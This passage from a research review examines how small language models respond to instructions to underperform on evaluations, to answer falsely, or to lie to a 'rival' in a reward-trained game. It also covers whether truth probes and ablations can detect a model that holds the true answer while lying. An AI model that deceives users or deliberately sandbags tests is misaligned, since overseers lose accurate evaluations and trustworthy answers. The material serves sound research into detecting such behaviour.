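| | Economics | 49.2 | 30.0 | 46.7 | 16.8 | 24.7 |
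| Phi-3.5-mini | Physics | 25.7 | 22.4 | 33.5 | 16.2 | 5.4 |
| | Law | 27.4 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 28.1 | 8.4 |
| | Psychology | 62.6 | 60.4 | 64.7 | 49.1 | 3.0 |
| | Economics | 52.2 | 51.2 | 52.1 | 43.1 | 3.0 |

Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction to underperform. Depending on the subject, they gave the same letter as usual on 61% to 89% of the questions. Cacioli's figures imply that both models also repeated between 60% and 82% of their usual wrong answers. This looks like habit, but a tendency to answer truthfully may also contribute, because a wrong answer may still be the model's best estimate.

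Llama changed its answers much more. It gave its usual letter on only 26% to 51% of the questions and moved toward the middle of the list. Options E and F, which had each made up about a tenth of its answers, rose to 31.8% and 26.1%. Cacioli measures this narrowing with entropy, which is highest when a model uses every letter equally often. By that measure, the spread of Llama's answers fell from the equivalent of about 9.5 equally used letters to about 6.2.

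Llama shifted its answers towards E and F regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions, the instruction to underperform raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points when the correct answer was E and lowered it by 22.7 points when the correct answer was A. Phi showed a weaker shift towards J, which was already its most common answer and rose from 18.8% to 28.9% of its responses.

Position alone can't explain Llama's results. A model that picked letters without regard to content would score about 10%, but Llama scored 41.8% in psychology. It kept about 65% of the psychology answers it normally got right, but only about a third of those it normally got wrong. The other three subjects show a gap in the same direction. If Llama had been avoiding right answers, it should have changed those more often than the wrong ones. More likely, its bias toward E and F overrides the answers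 it is less confident in, and it keeps those it is most confident in, which also tend to be right.

Cacioli kept the options in their original order and treats the analysis of letters as exploratory. Some of the shift could therefore come from where the dataset places its tempting wrong answers, and shuffling the options would show whether it does.

### Understanding the instruction and inverting an answer

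When asked for the least likely option, however, Qwen fell to 2.4% accuracy in economics, and Phi fell to 3.0% in both economics and psychology.

Cacioli writes that these two models' scores would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. With about 167 questions per subject, only four of the eight scores do, and Qwen's 12.0% in law is above chance. Across the four subjects combined, both models still scored clearly below chance. Qwen chose the right option on about 38 of some 670 questions and Phi on about 33, while guessing would give 67.

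It helps to know what complete avoidance would look like. Suppose a model never chose its usual answer and picked at random among the other nine options. It would still hit the right one occasionally, on questions where its usual answer was wrong:

expected accuracy = (100% − normal accuracy) ÷ 9

For Qwen and Phi, this comes to a little over 6% on average. Qwen scored 5.7% and Phi scored 4.9%, so both avoided their usual answers about as thoroughly as this imaginary model.

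Both models therefore have the skill to avoid a right answer, but they don't use it when a prompt tells them to underperform. According to Cacioli, this is because an instruction to avoid the right answer specifies an operation, while an instruction to underperform specifies only an outcome, which a model can reach without finding the right answer and avoiding it.

Cacioli sees the reverse problem in Llama, which responded to the instruction to underperform but couldn't reliably invert an answer. When the prompt asked for the least likely option, Llama still chose the right one on 34.3% of psychology questions, compared with the under 5% expected if it had avoided right answers completely.

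This seems too strong as a general claim about the model's abilities. The contrarian prompt lowered Llama's scores further than the least-likely prompt in every subject, so part of the shortfall must come from how the model responds to particular words. And Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later version, reversed about nine in ten of its judgments on true/false statements. Inverting an answer when there are two options only means giving the other one, but with ten options the model has to compare them all. Llama may have the simpler skill and lack the harder one.

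The split in Qwen and Phi could also have arisen because training made them resist giving misleading answers. This possibility is the best argument for a pull toward truth in small models. A model can name the option least likely to be correct without saying anything false, but an instruction to underperform on an evaluation asks for a misleading result. A model that resisted giving misleading answers would therefore follow the first instruction and not the second. Cacioli lists both resistance from alignment training and weak interpretation of the instruction as possible reasons the two models did not comply.

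The results of the struggling-student prompt are some evidence against resistance. Playing a weak student is harmless, so models should have little reason to resist it, yet Qwen's average score fell by only about one point and Phi's rose by about two. But a struggling undergraduate would still answer many questions correctly, so it's hard to say what score would count as compliance.

### Doubling a number

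The argument for habit rests on an instruction that asks for nothing dishonest. Farajidizaji and Raina told Qwen3.5 models to solve arithmetic problems and return twice the answer. This misleads nobody, because the person asking knows the rule and can halve the number. The 0.8B model still returned the undoubled number on about 60% of the problems it could solve, and the 2B model did so on more than a fifth. If small models stuck to correct answers because of a bias toward truth, they should not have had special trouble with doubling.

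A model can therefore fail in this way without any commitment to truth. Missing skill doesn't explain every failure either, since the 27B model doubled reliably on two of the three arithmetic datasets but not on the third.

This shows that habit can produce the failure, but not that it does so when the instruction asks for a wrong answer. The 2B model's results are hard for this account to explain. The model stuck to the correct answer about four times as often when the prompt asked for a wrong option or the opposite sentiment as when it asked for a doubled number. Because these results all come from one model with one training history, the difference might seem to be due to the conflict with truth.

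The tasks differ in too many other ways for that. The model wrote a reply only in the arithmetic task, where even an incorrect doubling counted as compliance. The habit could also be stronger for multiple-choice questions than for word problems.

Unclear wording is a less plausible cause. All three sentiment prompts set out the two steps about as plainly as the doubling prompts do, and the 2B model still gave the true label for most texts. On the reading-comprehension questions, its failure rates under the three wordings averaged 98%, with a standard deviation of only 0.57 points. The model must therefore have failed on at least 97% of the questions it could answer with each wording, including the one that spells out the steps. So Cacioli's point about vague instructions fits the 7-billion-parameter Qwen well but doesn't apply to this smaller model.

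The layout of the prompts may also strengthen the habit. Every prompt ends with the cue "Answer:", after a line such as "Return only one letter: A, B, C, or D." Exam questions usually have this layout, and in most text that uses it, the right answer comes next. The instruction to do something different is at the top, before the question and sometimes before a whole passage.

### The larger Llama

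Missing skill explains failures to comply better in small models than in large ones. Under Long and colleagues' deceptive prompt, Llama-3.1-70B complied much less than the 8B version on plain statements, although it is more capable. When asked normally, it correctly judged 90% of statements joined by "or", compared with 53% for the 8B version.

It can also invert its verdicts. On CommonClaim, a set of assorted claims generated by GPT-3, its accuracy fell from 78% under the neutral prompt to 36% under the deceptive one. For every 78 verdicts it would normally have got right, it must have reversed at least 42, or 54%. A model that can do this on miscellaneous claims presumably has the skill to do it on statements about which country a city is in.

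The 70B model's behaviour is thus the main evidence for some kind of resistance. The prompt is well suited to provoke resistance because it describes the model as dishonest and requires it to "always be deceptive". Perhaps Meta's training made the larger model more likely to refuse such requests.

But habit could also explain the result if the larger model is more confident in its usual answers. An instruction that shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount changes an answer with 99.99% probability far less often than one with 90% probability. This explanation requires the model's confidence to have grown faster with size than its responsiveness to instructions, and Long and colleagues' accuracy figures can't show whether it did. Some of the 70B model's middling scores may also reflect a bias toward one of the two replies.

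Results from the older Llama-2-70B are harder to explain by a tendency to answer truthfully. It gave wrong verdicts under most of Campbell and colleagues' prompts that told it to lie, but mostly correct ones when told only to swap the labels "True" and "False". A model that resisted lying should have done the opposite, since swapping the labels deceives no one.

### What "objective" means for a model

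Farajidizaji and Raina write that the largest Qwen3.5 model sometimes reverts to "the familiar arithmetic objective". Elsewhere in the paper, they use "objective" to refer to next-word prediction during training. Neither use implies that the model wants to give correct answers, though readers could easily take it that way.

A training objective is a quantity that training improves by adjusting the model's parameters, such as the probability the model assigns to the actual next word. The objective is part of the training procedure, so the finished model doesn't need to calculate it.

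A task objective is what a prompt asks for, or what people normally want from that kind of task, and researchers use it to score answers. When Farajidizaji and Raina say a model reverts to the familiar objective, they mean its output matches what people usually want from an arithmetic problem.

The claim that truth is the model's own objective is much stronger than the claim that it tells the truth out of habit. It implies that a model prevented from conveying the truth in one way will tend to find another. Told to name a wrong capital, such a model might refuse, hint at the right answer, or give the wrong one and correct it a sentence later. A model with only a habit would give the usual answer or fail to, without trying another way to convey the truth.

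Some replies, such as Llama-2's "wink wink" and its sarcasm alert, do look like indirect attempts to convey the truth. But such jokes are common in human writing, so a model could produce them without that aim.

### OpenAI's rules on requested falsehoods

Accounts that describe a conflict between honesty and obedience assume that developers want both from a model and that it can't provide both in these cases. But OpenAI's published rules mostly don't put the two in conflict.

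The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, states that by default the assistant should not mislead anyone, either by making false statements or by withholding important information (OpenAI, 2025). This is a user-level rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the levels of authority, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. The user or anyone higher up can therefore override the rule against lying, but only with an explicit instruction, not an implicit one.

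The document gives the example of a user who wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article. The assistant should supply them, and this doesn't count as lying, because the user has no reason to expect the truth. By the same reasoning, if a user asks for the capital of Australia and tells the model to answer incorrectly, the model should give a wrong answer.

A ban on a word doesn't explicitly ask for a falsehood, so the rule against lying still applies. In a comparable example, a developer forbids imperial units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. In the approved reply, the model says it can't answer in miles and then gives the distance in kilometres. Switching to kilometres without mentioning the conflict counts as a violation because it misleads the user.

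By analogy, a model that may not say "California" should admit that it can't name the state, not answer "Nevada". The forbidden-fact task rules out that admission because it allows only one word. The ban on the correct word therefore comes closest, of the instructions in these experiments, to creating a real conflict between OpenAI's aims, while the explicit instruction to answer wrongly hardly creates one.

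Cacioli's order to underperform is somewhere in between. It is explicit, but someone other than the person who wrote it might rely on the test score. According to the October 2025 document, the model should follow developers' requests without policing the truth, but using its output to mislead others may break OpenAI's usage policies. That places the responsibility mainly on the developer.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI describes faithfulness to human intent as its foundation. Another of the five values, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Neither value seems to rule out giving a wrong answer that a user has knowingly asked for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared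 the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. But the review has a section on the rule against lying, so the details of the October 2025 exceptions may have changed.

The October 2025 version also forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and a section OpenAI added the month before is titled "No other objectives". If one of its models refused to give a harmless wrong answer because it had adopted truth as an objective of its own, OpenAI would have reason to treat the refusal as a training fault.

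None of this explains why a particular model fails. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they can fall short of it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, which the Spec prohibits. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, calls the Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it. The Qwen, Llama and Phi models come from other companies, which may have trained them to different standards.

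### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The doubling argument would be much stronger if the harmless instruction used the same questions and answer format as the dishonest one. A researcher could ask for the letter *after* the correct one, with A following D, and compare this with a request for any incorrect option. Both require the model to find the correct letter and then give a different one, but the first is a simple code that misleads nobody. If models gave the correct letter equally often in both cases, the conflict with truth would explain little of the failure. If they gave it much more often when asked for an incorrect option, the difference would be hard to explain by habit or missing skill.

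A test could also vary the stated purpose while keeping the operation the same. One prompt might ask for a wrong option to deceive a user, and another for a wrong option to include in a quiz. Only a model that resists deceit should respond differently to the two. Llama-3.1-70B is the obvious model to test, since Long and colleagues used a single deceptive prompt, which stressed dishonesty as much as possible.

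Missing skill is the easiest explanation to isolate, because some ordinary questions require the same skill as answering incorrectly. To answer "Which of these cities is not the capital of Australia?" truthfully, a model has to pick a city other than Canberra. A model that can't answer such questions lacks the skill. If it can answer them but still gives "Canberra" when told to name the capital incorrectly, the cause must be habit, resistance or a failure to connect the instruction with the skill. Cacioli's least-likely prompt is close to this test, and Qwen and Phi passed it.

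Idioms can help separate the effect of habit from the effect of truth, because the last word of a proverb is highly predictable but changing it doesn't produce a false claim. Rana's prompts for Qwen2.5-7B include both idioms and facts, with a measured starting probability for each expected word. If bans on the expected word failed equally often for idioms and facts with the same starting probability, habit would explain the failures better than truth. If they failed more often for facts, the truth of the answer might also contribute.

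The easiest experiment would change only the end of Farajidizaji and Raina's prompts, from "Answer:" to "Incorrect option:". The task, the skill it requires and the false answer it calls for would stay the same. If the 2B model then failed much less often, that would suggest it had mostly been completing a familiar layout.

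## Does the model still hold the true answer while it gives a false one?

A model that answers "Melbourne" when told to lie about Australia's capital still answers "Canberra" when asked normally. Its parameters don't change between prompts, so the lie can't remove the fact from the model. It is less clear what happens to "Canberra" during the run that produces "Melbourne". The model might carry both answers to the last layer, or it might recall the true one and then overwrite it. Or the instruction might redirect the computation so early that the model never fully recalls the true answer.

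The first two accounts differ on whether the true answer survives. If scattered components only lower the score of one word, most of what the model recalled should remain, as Llama-2's sensible substitute answers suggest. If the model reverses its own estimate of the truth, the reversed estimate might replace the original. Neither account predicts that the model skips recall, and Llama-3.1-8B's far-below-chance scores under a deceptive prompt make that unlikely on true/false questions. Skipped recall is harder to rule out for bans and open questions, where almost any word would follow the instruction.

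### A verdict readable by mid-depth

Long and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the last position before the verdict. For each layer and each type of prompt (neutral, truthful and deceptive), they trained a probe on 5,000 statements to predict the verdict the prompt called for, then tested it on 5,000 others. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma under all three prompts. Probes can therefore predict the verdict from activations about halfway through the model, whether the verdict is right or wrong.

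They infer from this that "the model's factual signal is preserved" and that later layers only select the opposite word. They add that probes can't prove this causally, and they did no patching.

A probe trained on the model's verdict doesn't show that the model still holds the true answer. The probe would be just as accurate if the model discarded the truth at layer 10 and kept only the plan to answer "False". Relabelling the deceptive runs with the truth wouldn't help where the model obeyed the instruction to lie, because every label would switch. The new probe would have the same weights with opposite signs, and the same accuracy. The informative cases are the statements on which the model disobeyed, because its verdict matches the truth only on those.

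Long and colleagues also argue that a single boundary predicts the verdict under all three prompts, although they describe training a separate probe for each prompt. A single boundary would favour the opposite conclusion. Given a true statement, the model should answer "True" under an honest prompt and "False" under a deceptive one, so a probe that predicts both verdicts must be tracking the model's answer rather than whether the statement is true.

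Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a vector of activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The dictionaries had 16,384 features per layer for Gemma and about 128,000 for Llama. The researchers averaged the features over all the statements in a dataset under each prompt, then compared the averages. The truthful and neutral prompts gave nearly the same features, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 throughout. Between the truthful and deceptive prompts, similarity in Llama fell steeply over about layers 10 to 15. This also happened on open-domain claims, where true and false statements were not separated in a two-dimensional plot of the activity.

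But averaging over true and false statements together mostly cancels whatever distinguishes them and leaves the effect of the prompt. The shift therefore shows when the instruction changes the model's activity, but it is weak evidence of whether the model still holds the true answer. The individual features that Long and colleagues link to deception have the same problem. A feature that is active almost only under the truthful prompt could be responding to the request for honesty, regardless of the statement.

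### A game with an ally and a rival

Jayabahu designed a task that separates the truth from the answer the model should give. In each trial, the system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It replies in a letter code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, that changes from trial to trial, so no letter consistently stands for either value.

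If the flag is 1 and the code is as above, the labels are:

| | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter to give | K | L |

In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards and penalties. The model gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying to an ally. It gained 1.5 points for lying to a rival and lost 2 for telling a rival the truth. After training, it lied to rivals on every trial and told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time.

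Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on the ally trials, where the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Training a probe for the prescribed answer with the same procedure would use the same activity and labels, so it would produce exactly the same probe. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". Neither more ally trials nor high accuracy on new ones can show whether the probe detects the true bit or the prescribed answer. Only the rival trials can, because there the two are always opposite.

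The usual metric for such a probe is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen trial labelled 1 a higher score than a randomly chosen trial labelled 0, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, random scores average 0.5, and a perfectly backward ranking has an AUROC of 0.

Consider four rival trials with invented probe scores:

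| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

To score the probe on truth, pair each trial whose true bit is 1 (B and D) with each whose true bit is 0 (A and C). Of the four pairs, only B and C are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1/4. To score it on the prescribed answer, use the same four pairs but expect A and C to rank higher. Now B and C are the only pair in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 3/4. Every pair is right under one label and wrong under the other, and a tie adds half to both, so the two scores must sum to one:

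AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

A probe that scores near zero on truth predicts the prescribed answer almost perfectly, whatever the model is doing internally.

### Fitting on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally and rival trials together, using the true bit as the label. At the final layer of the reward-trained Gemma, it scored 1.000 on the rival trials in all three separately trained copies. A probe fitted only on ally trials, with the same label, averaged 0.006 on those rival trials. That low score alone therefore doesn't show that training taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it.

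The same contrast appeared in other models, including some that had only instructions to lie to rivals and no reward training:

| Model | Source of the lying | Rival trials answered falsely | AUROC, ally trials only | AUROC, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
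| Qwen2.5-14B | Instructions | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Mistral is the exception because it never learned to lie selectively. It gave every rival the same value, which was wrong about half the time, and the probe fitted on ally cases didn't reverse.

The mixed probe must be using more than the prescribed answer and the user's role to produce the last column. To match the truth, a probe that used only those two would need an output that rises with the prescribed answer on ally trials and falls with it on rival trials, which no weighted sum of the two can do. In four reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the directions of the mixed probe and the ally-fitted probe was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer, an angle of a little under 60 degrees. The mixed probe therefore isn't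 the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, which would give a cosine of −1.

The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted one about 350, so some of the improvement could come from the extra data. Jayabahu didn't keep the mixed probe's scores on new ally trials, which would have shown directly whether one probe recovers the true bit in both situations. Still, a linear probe could recover the true bit from the final layer of a model that was about to lie about it.

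### Two good probes that disagree

Jayabahu found a second way to get a misleading reversal, this time without reward training. Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights fixed, received 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, ranging from a hint to a strict rule. Jayabahu fitted a new truth probe on the ally trials for each version, and also fitted a single probe on a reference version and used it unchanged on the other 14.

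The refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as though some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth and others didn't. The frozen probe never scored below 0.875. On one version, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both were applied to the same activity, so the difference could only come from the probes.

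Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread in probe scores. Under each of two wordings, the model lied to rivals on almost exactly 80% of trials, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 for one wording and 0.080 for the other.

Freezing a probe doesn't work for every task, though. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe from the original game unchanged to a related task, its score in the reward-trained Gemma fell as low as 0.282. A probe refitted on the new task reached 1.000.

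### What this means for the "reversed" truth direction

The reversed truth directions in studies of instructed lying may have the same cause. Some of the probes that Campbell and colleagues trained on honest runs were only 10% accurate about the truth on lying runs, which makes them 90% accurate about the answer the lying prompt called for. These probes may have tracked the answer the prompt called for, rather than the truth, even on honest runs.

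Training a probe on lying runs has the reverse problem, because every true statement in those runs requires the answer "False". The probe could be detecting either truth or the opposite of the coming answer. Yang and colleagues also computed their directions separately for each prompt, so a growing answer signal could have rotated those directions while the truth signal stayed the same.

This happened in Jayabahu's models. In one copy of the reward-trained Gemma, the ally-fitted probe fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, a reversal as sharp as any in the lying studies. Yet the mixed probe read the true bit perfectly from layer 4 to the end. So a reversed direction doesn't by itself show that the model overwrote the truth. The Gemma result doesn't prove that the truth survived in Campbell and colleagues' Llama-2, and Jayabahu doesn't claim to explain other researchers' results.

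Experiments by Mallen and colleagues (2024), as Jayabahu summarises them, are consistent with a model still holding the true answer while it gives a false one. They fine-tuned models to answer wrongly in certain contexts and trained probes in contexts where the models answered truthfully. When applied to the untruthful contexts, probes on middle layers usually still recovered the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's false answer. Probes trained on correct answers within the untruthful contexts recovered those answers nearly as well as in truthful contexts.

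### Stated, inferred and recalled truths

The main limit of Jayabahu's result is that the system prompt states the secret bit. Even a probe with perfect accuracy might only be reading a copy of the bit carried forward from the prompt, not anything the model worked out, let alone a fact it learned in training. Copying is quite plausible because a probe can already read the bit by layer 4.

Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit. One prompt gives the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21 items, and sets the bit to 1 if the first queue is shorter. Other prompts reverse the rule or swap the numbers, so the model has to use both the rule and the relative lengths to work out the bit.

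In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. The delay suggests that the model had to compute the bit first. The probe does not appear to have done the computation itself, since both ingredients were already perfectly readable at layers 8 and 16 while the bit was not. A probe fitted on two of the four prompt templates scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onward.

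This is better evidence that a model can retain a true answer it has inferred, but the models lied much less reliably. Gemma lied on 54.5% of the rival trials and answered allies correctly on only 73.3%. Qwen2.5-14B gave similar probe results and lied on 63.9%. All three attempts to use rewards to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed. The clearest case of lying therefore involved a stated bit rather than an inferred one, and neither kind of bit was a fact from training.

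Later layers may not use the truth that a probe can read. Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activity on rival trials. This made at most two answers in 1,000 truthful, even when the addition was larger than the activity itself typically is. In the instructed Gemma, on rival trials where the bit was 1, pushing the activity either way along the ally-fitted probe's direction varied the rate of truthful answers from 16% to 93%. Pushing along the mixed probe's direction varied it only from 37% to 52%.

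The more accurate reading of truth had less influence on the answer, as expected if the truth is left over from earlier processing and later layers mostly don't use it. The experiment can't establish this, because it pushed every trial the same way and may simply have favoured one answer. Removing the truth direction would be a cleaner test, but when Jayabahu tried it, a fresh probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so the model's unchanged behaviour didn't show that it wasn't using the information.

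### Glimpses of recalled answers

For facts from training, the most direct evidence comes from the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as though it were the last. Rana applied it to Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that banned a particular word. In cases where the model was at least 80% likely to give the word without the ban but obeyed the ban, the word's probability still rose until about layer 25, then fell to an average of 0.22. Without the ban, it ended at 0.93. The model apparently begins to form the usual answer before shifting to another.

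This is weak evidence that the model recalls the answer, because only a fifth of the prompts ask for facts, and the word's probability could also rise because the model copies it from the ban. One possible control is to ban "Paris" in a question about Italy and check whether its probability rises in the same layers.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier work in which such decoding revealed facts that a model had been told not to disclose. A low score in the final layer therefore doesn't mean that the information is gone. A word's score could fall because a component cancels the recalled answer, or because a component promotes a rival word and leaves the answer in place.

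In the example from Huan and colleagues, the model couldn't have copied "Canberra" from the prompt, which never mentioned it. The word appeared in late layers at the question mark, so the model must have recalled it. A transformer can't change what it computed at an earlier position, so whatever was at the question mark stayed there while the model produced "Melbourne" a few tokens later.

But "Canberra" may have appeared too late for the model to use it. Each layer can read from earlier positions only what the layers below it have written there. If "Canberra" first appears at the question mark in a late layer, only later layers can read it when producing the answer. The example shows that the true answer was present somewhere in the run, but not that it was ever present at the position that produced the false answer.

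### What patching brings in and ablation does not

Restoring a true answer by intervening on the model suggests that the model had it all along, but how strongly depends on what the intervention adds.

Campbell and colleagues made a lying Llama-2 answer truthfully by inserting the outputs of attention heads from an honest run. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an output copied from another run depends on all of that run's earlier layers. The honest run may have worked out that the statement was true before it reached the copied heads, so the patch could have supplied the correct answer even if the lying run didn't contain it.

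Copying from an honest run on a different statement would help show whether the heads carry only the instruction to be honest or the verdict itself. For example, the honest run could judge "Tokyo is in Japan" while the lying run judges "Paris is in Italy". The patched model should answer "False", which is the truth about Paris, if the heads carry only the instruction, and "True" if they carry the verdict. Averaging over many questions also avoids copying the verdict. Huan and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B more honest by adding an average difference between honest and lying prompts, and that average couldn't have contained the answer to a particular question, such as the capital of Australia.

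Huan and colleagues stopped the model from lying by ablating 12 attention heads, that is, by setting their outputs to zero. The zeros contained no information about any capital, so the model must have supplied the right answers itself. The evidence is stronger because they asked open questions. A model too damaged to follow its instructions could still get half of a set of true/false questions right by guessing, but it would hardly ever guess that Australia's capital is Canberra.

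The result shows that recall was still available under the lying prompt, but not that it took place in the original lying run. Deleting "tell a lie" from the prompt would also bring back the right answer, but that wouldn't be evidence of what the model held while lying. If the 12 heads just carry the instruction forward, ablating them is much like deleting it. Heimersheim and Nanda's warning about backup heads also applies, because the damaged model may do work that the intact one didn't.

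Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, draws a stronger conclusion from another set of heads in seven models, arguing that the models register an error and then override it. The heads whose output changed most under an instruction to lie overlapped with those that responded most to a user's false claim. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey set to zero the heads that respond both to a user's false claims and to false statements in general. The model's accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%, so its knowledge evidently doesn't depend on those heads.

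For instructed lying, however, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between lying and honest prompts. A head could rank highly because it carries the instruction, even if it carries no information about whether the statement is true. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that a lying model still represents the truth.

### An experiment on recalled facts

An experiment could test Jayabahu's mixed probe on statements whose truth the model has to recall, such as statements about which country a city is in. Half of the training examples would come from honest prompts and half from lying prompts, with the same total as for the probe trained only on honest runs. Random code letters would stand for "true" and "false". The test would use new topics and new wordings of the instruction, with separate results for honest and lying runs. It should also include statements about facts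 the model doesn't know. If the probe could tell which of those were true, it would be picking up clues in the statements instead of recall.

The three possibilities predict different results on the lying runs:

| What happens to the truth | Mixed probe on lying runs |
|---|---|
| The model keeps it beside the false answer | Accurate through the last layer |
| The model overwrites it | Accurate in middle layers, then near chance |
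| The model never fully recalls it | Near chance throughout, though accurate on honest runs |

A probe still couldn't show that the model can use the true answer it holds. To show that, researchers would have to ablate components too late for the model to start recalling the answer again. On open questions, they could first find the layer from which they can block the last position's attention to all earlier words in an honest run and still get the answer "Canberra". They would then apply the same block to a lying run and switch off only the later components that suppress "Canberra".

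If "Canberra" came back, the last position must have held either the answer or enough information about Australia for the remaining MLP layers to produce it. If the answer came back only when the ablation started earlier, while the model could still attend to the question, the ablation probably just removed the instruction, and the model then retrieved the fact.

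## How few parts decide the outcome, and can they be explained?

By altering a small fraction of a model, researchers can change whether it gives a wrong answer on request. Three studies counted how many parts this takes:

| | Wang and colleagues | Campbell and colleagues | Huan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Task | Avoid a forbidden correct word | Reverse a true/false verdict | Answer an open question falsely |
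| Count | 35 of 1,057 components | 46 of 5,120 heads | 12 of 1,024 heads |
| Share | 3.3% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Intervention | Copy outputs from a competing run into a non-competing one | Copy outputs from an honest run into a lying one | Set outputs to zero |
| Test for the count | Together they match the full suppression | Leaving any one out of the patch lowers accuracy | Without them, errors fall to the usual rate |

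The last two percentages are close but may not estimate the same quantity, because the methods behind them could give very different counts for the same mechanism. Suppose a single early head carries the instruction to the end of the prompt, where twenty later heads read it and each lower the correct word's score a little. Zeroing the early head would stop the behaviour, so Huan and colleagues' method would give a count of one. Wang and colleagues' method would find the twenty later heads but miss the early one, which has no direct effect on the score. Campbell and colleagues' method might find none of them, because leaving one of twenty similar heads out of the patch would rarely change a verdict.

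The number of heads found also depends on how each search was done. Campbell and colleagues found their 46 heads by searching only 320, and they measured accuracy on 50 statements. Each statement was worth two percentage points, so a head had to change at least one verdict to count. With 500 statements, they would probably have found more heads.

Huan and colleagues added heads to their list one at a time, so they could have missed a smaller set, for instance if two heads matter only as a pair. Their count also leaves out the MLP layers, although zeroing some of those made the model worse at lying too.

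The 35 components in Llama-2-7B only have to match the net suppression, which is what remains after other components push the forbidden word back up. The number of components also doesn't indicate how strong the suppression is. In the 7B model, 35 components are enough to divide the odds of the correct answer by about 1,135, compared with about 18,000 for 36 components in the 13B model and about 6,000 for 34 in the 70B model.

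### Why the separate effects don't add up

When Wang and colleagues patched components together, the suppression was larger than the sum of the components' separate scores. The gap was small for the first few components, and the effects were closer to additive in the 13B and 70B models than in the 7B model. The sum of the separate scores would reach the full effect only with more than 35 components, if at all.

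The softmax function could produce such a gap even if the components don't interact. Suppose the words other than "California" have a total weight of 100, of which "Nevada" has 1, and two components each multiply the weight of "Nevada" by ten. Either alone raises the total from 100 to 109, which divides the odds of "California" by 1.09. Both together raise "Nevada" to 100 and the total to 199, which divides the odds by 1.99. Multiplying the separate effects gives only 1.09 × 1.09, or about 1.19.

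A component that has little effect alone can therefore matter a good deal in combination with others. Wang and colleagues' ranking may underrate such components because it is based on each component's individual effect.

### A short list without a simple rule

Although there are only 35 components, they hold about a billion parameters, or 15% of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Each of the 28 attention heads has about 2.1 million parameters, and each of the 7 MLP layers has about 135 million.

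The list could be much easier to explain if its heads share a property. Wang and colleagues measured how much attention each head gives the forbidden word. They also calculated a suppression score, which measures how far a head lowers a word it reads compared with other words. A more negative score means stronger suppression. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the rest, and their average suppression score was −1.22, compared with 0.12 for the rest.

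Some heads don't fit these averages. The head L31H27 is on the list even though it gives the forbidden word almost no attention and has a suppression score of only −0.4. L19H13 attends to the word more and suppresses it more strongly, but it isn't on the list. Attention is also uneven in the 13B model, where two heads ranked next to each other give the forbidden word 40.2% and 1.04% of their attention.

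Knowing what a head attends to and how it changes a word's score is evidently not enough to tell whether the head contributes to the suppression.

### The California example

A simple program for the forbidden-fact task would find the most likely answer, check whether it is the forbidden word, and if so give the next most likely one. Unlike this program, Llama-2-7B sometimes drops an answer that the prompt allows.

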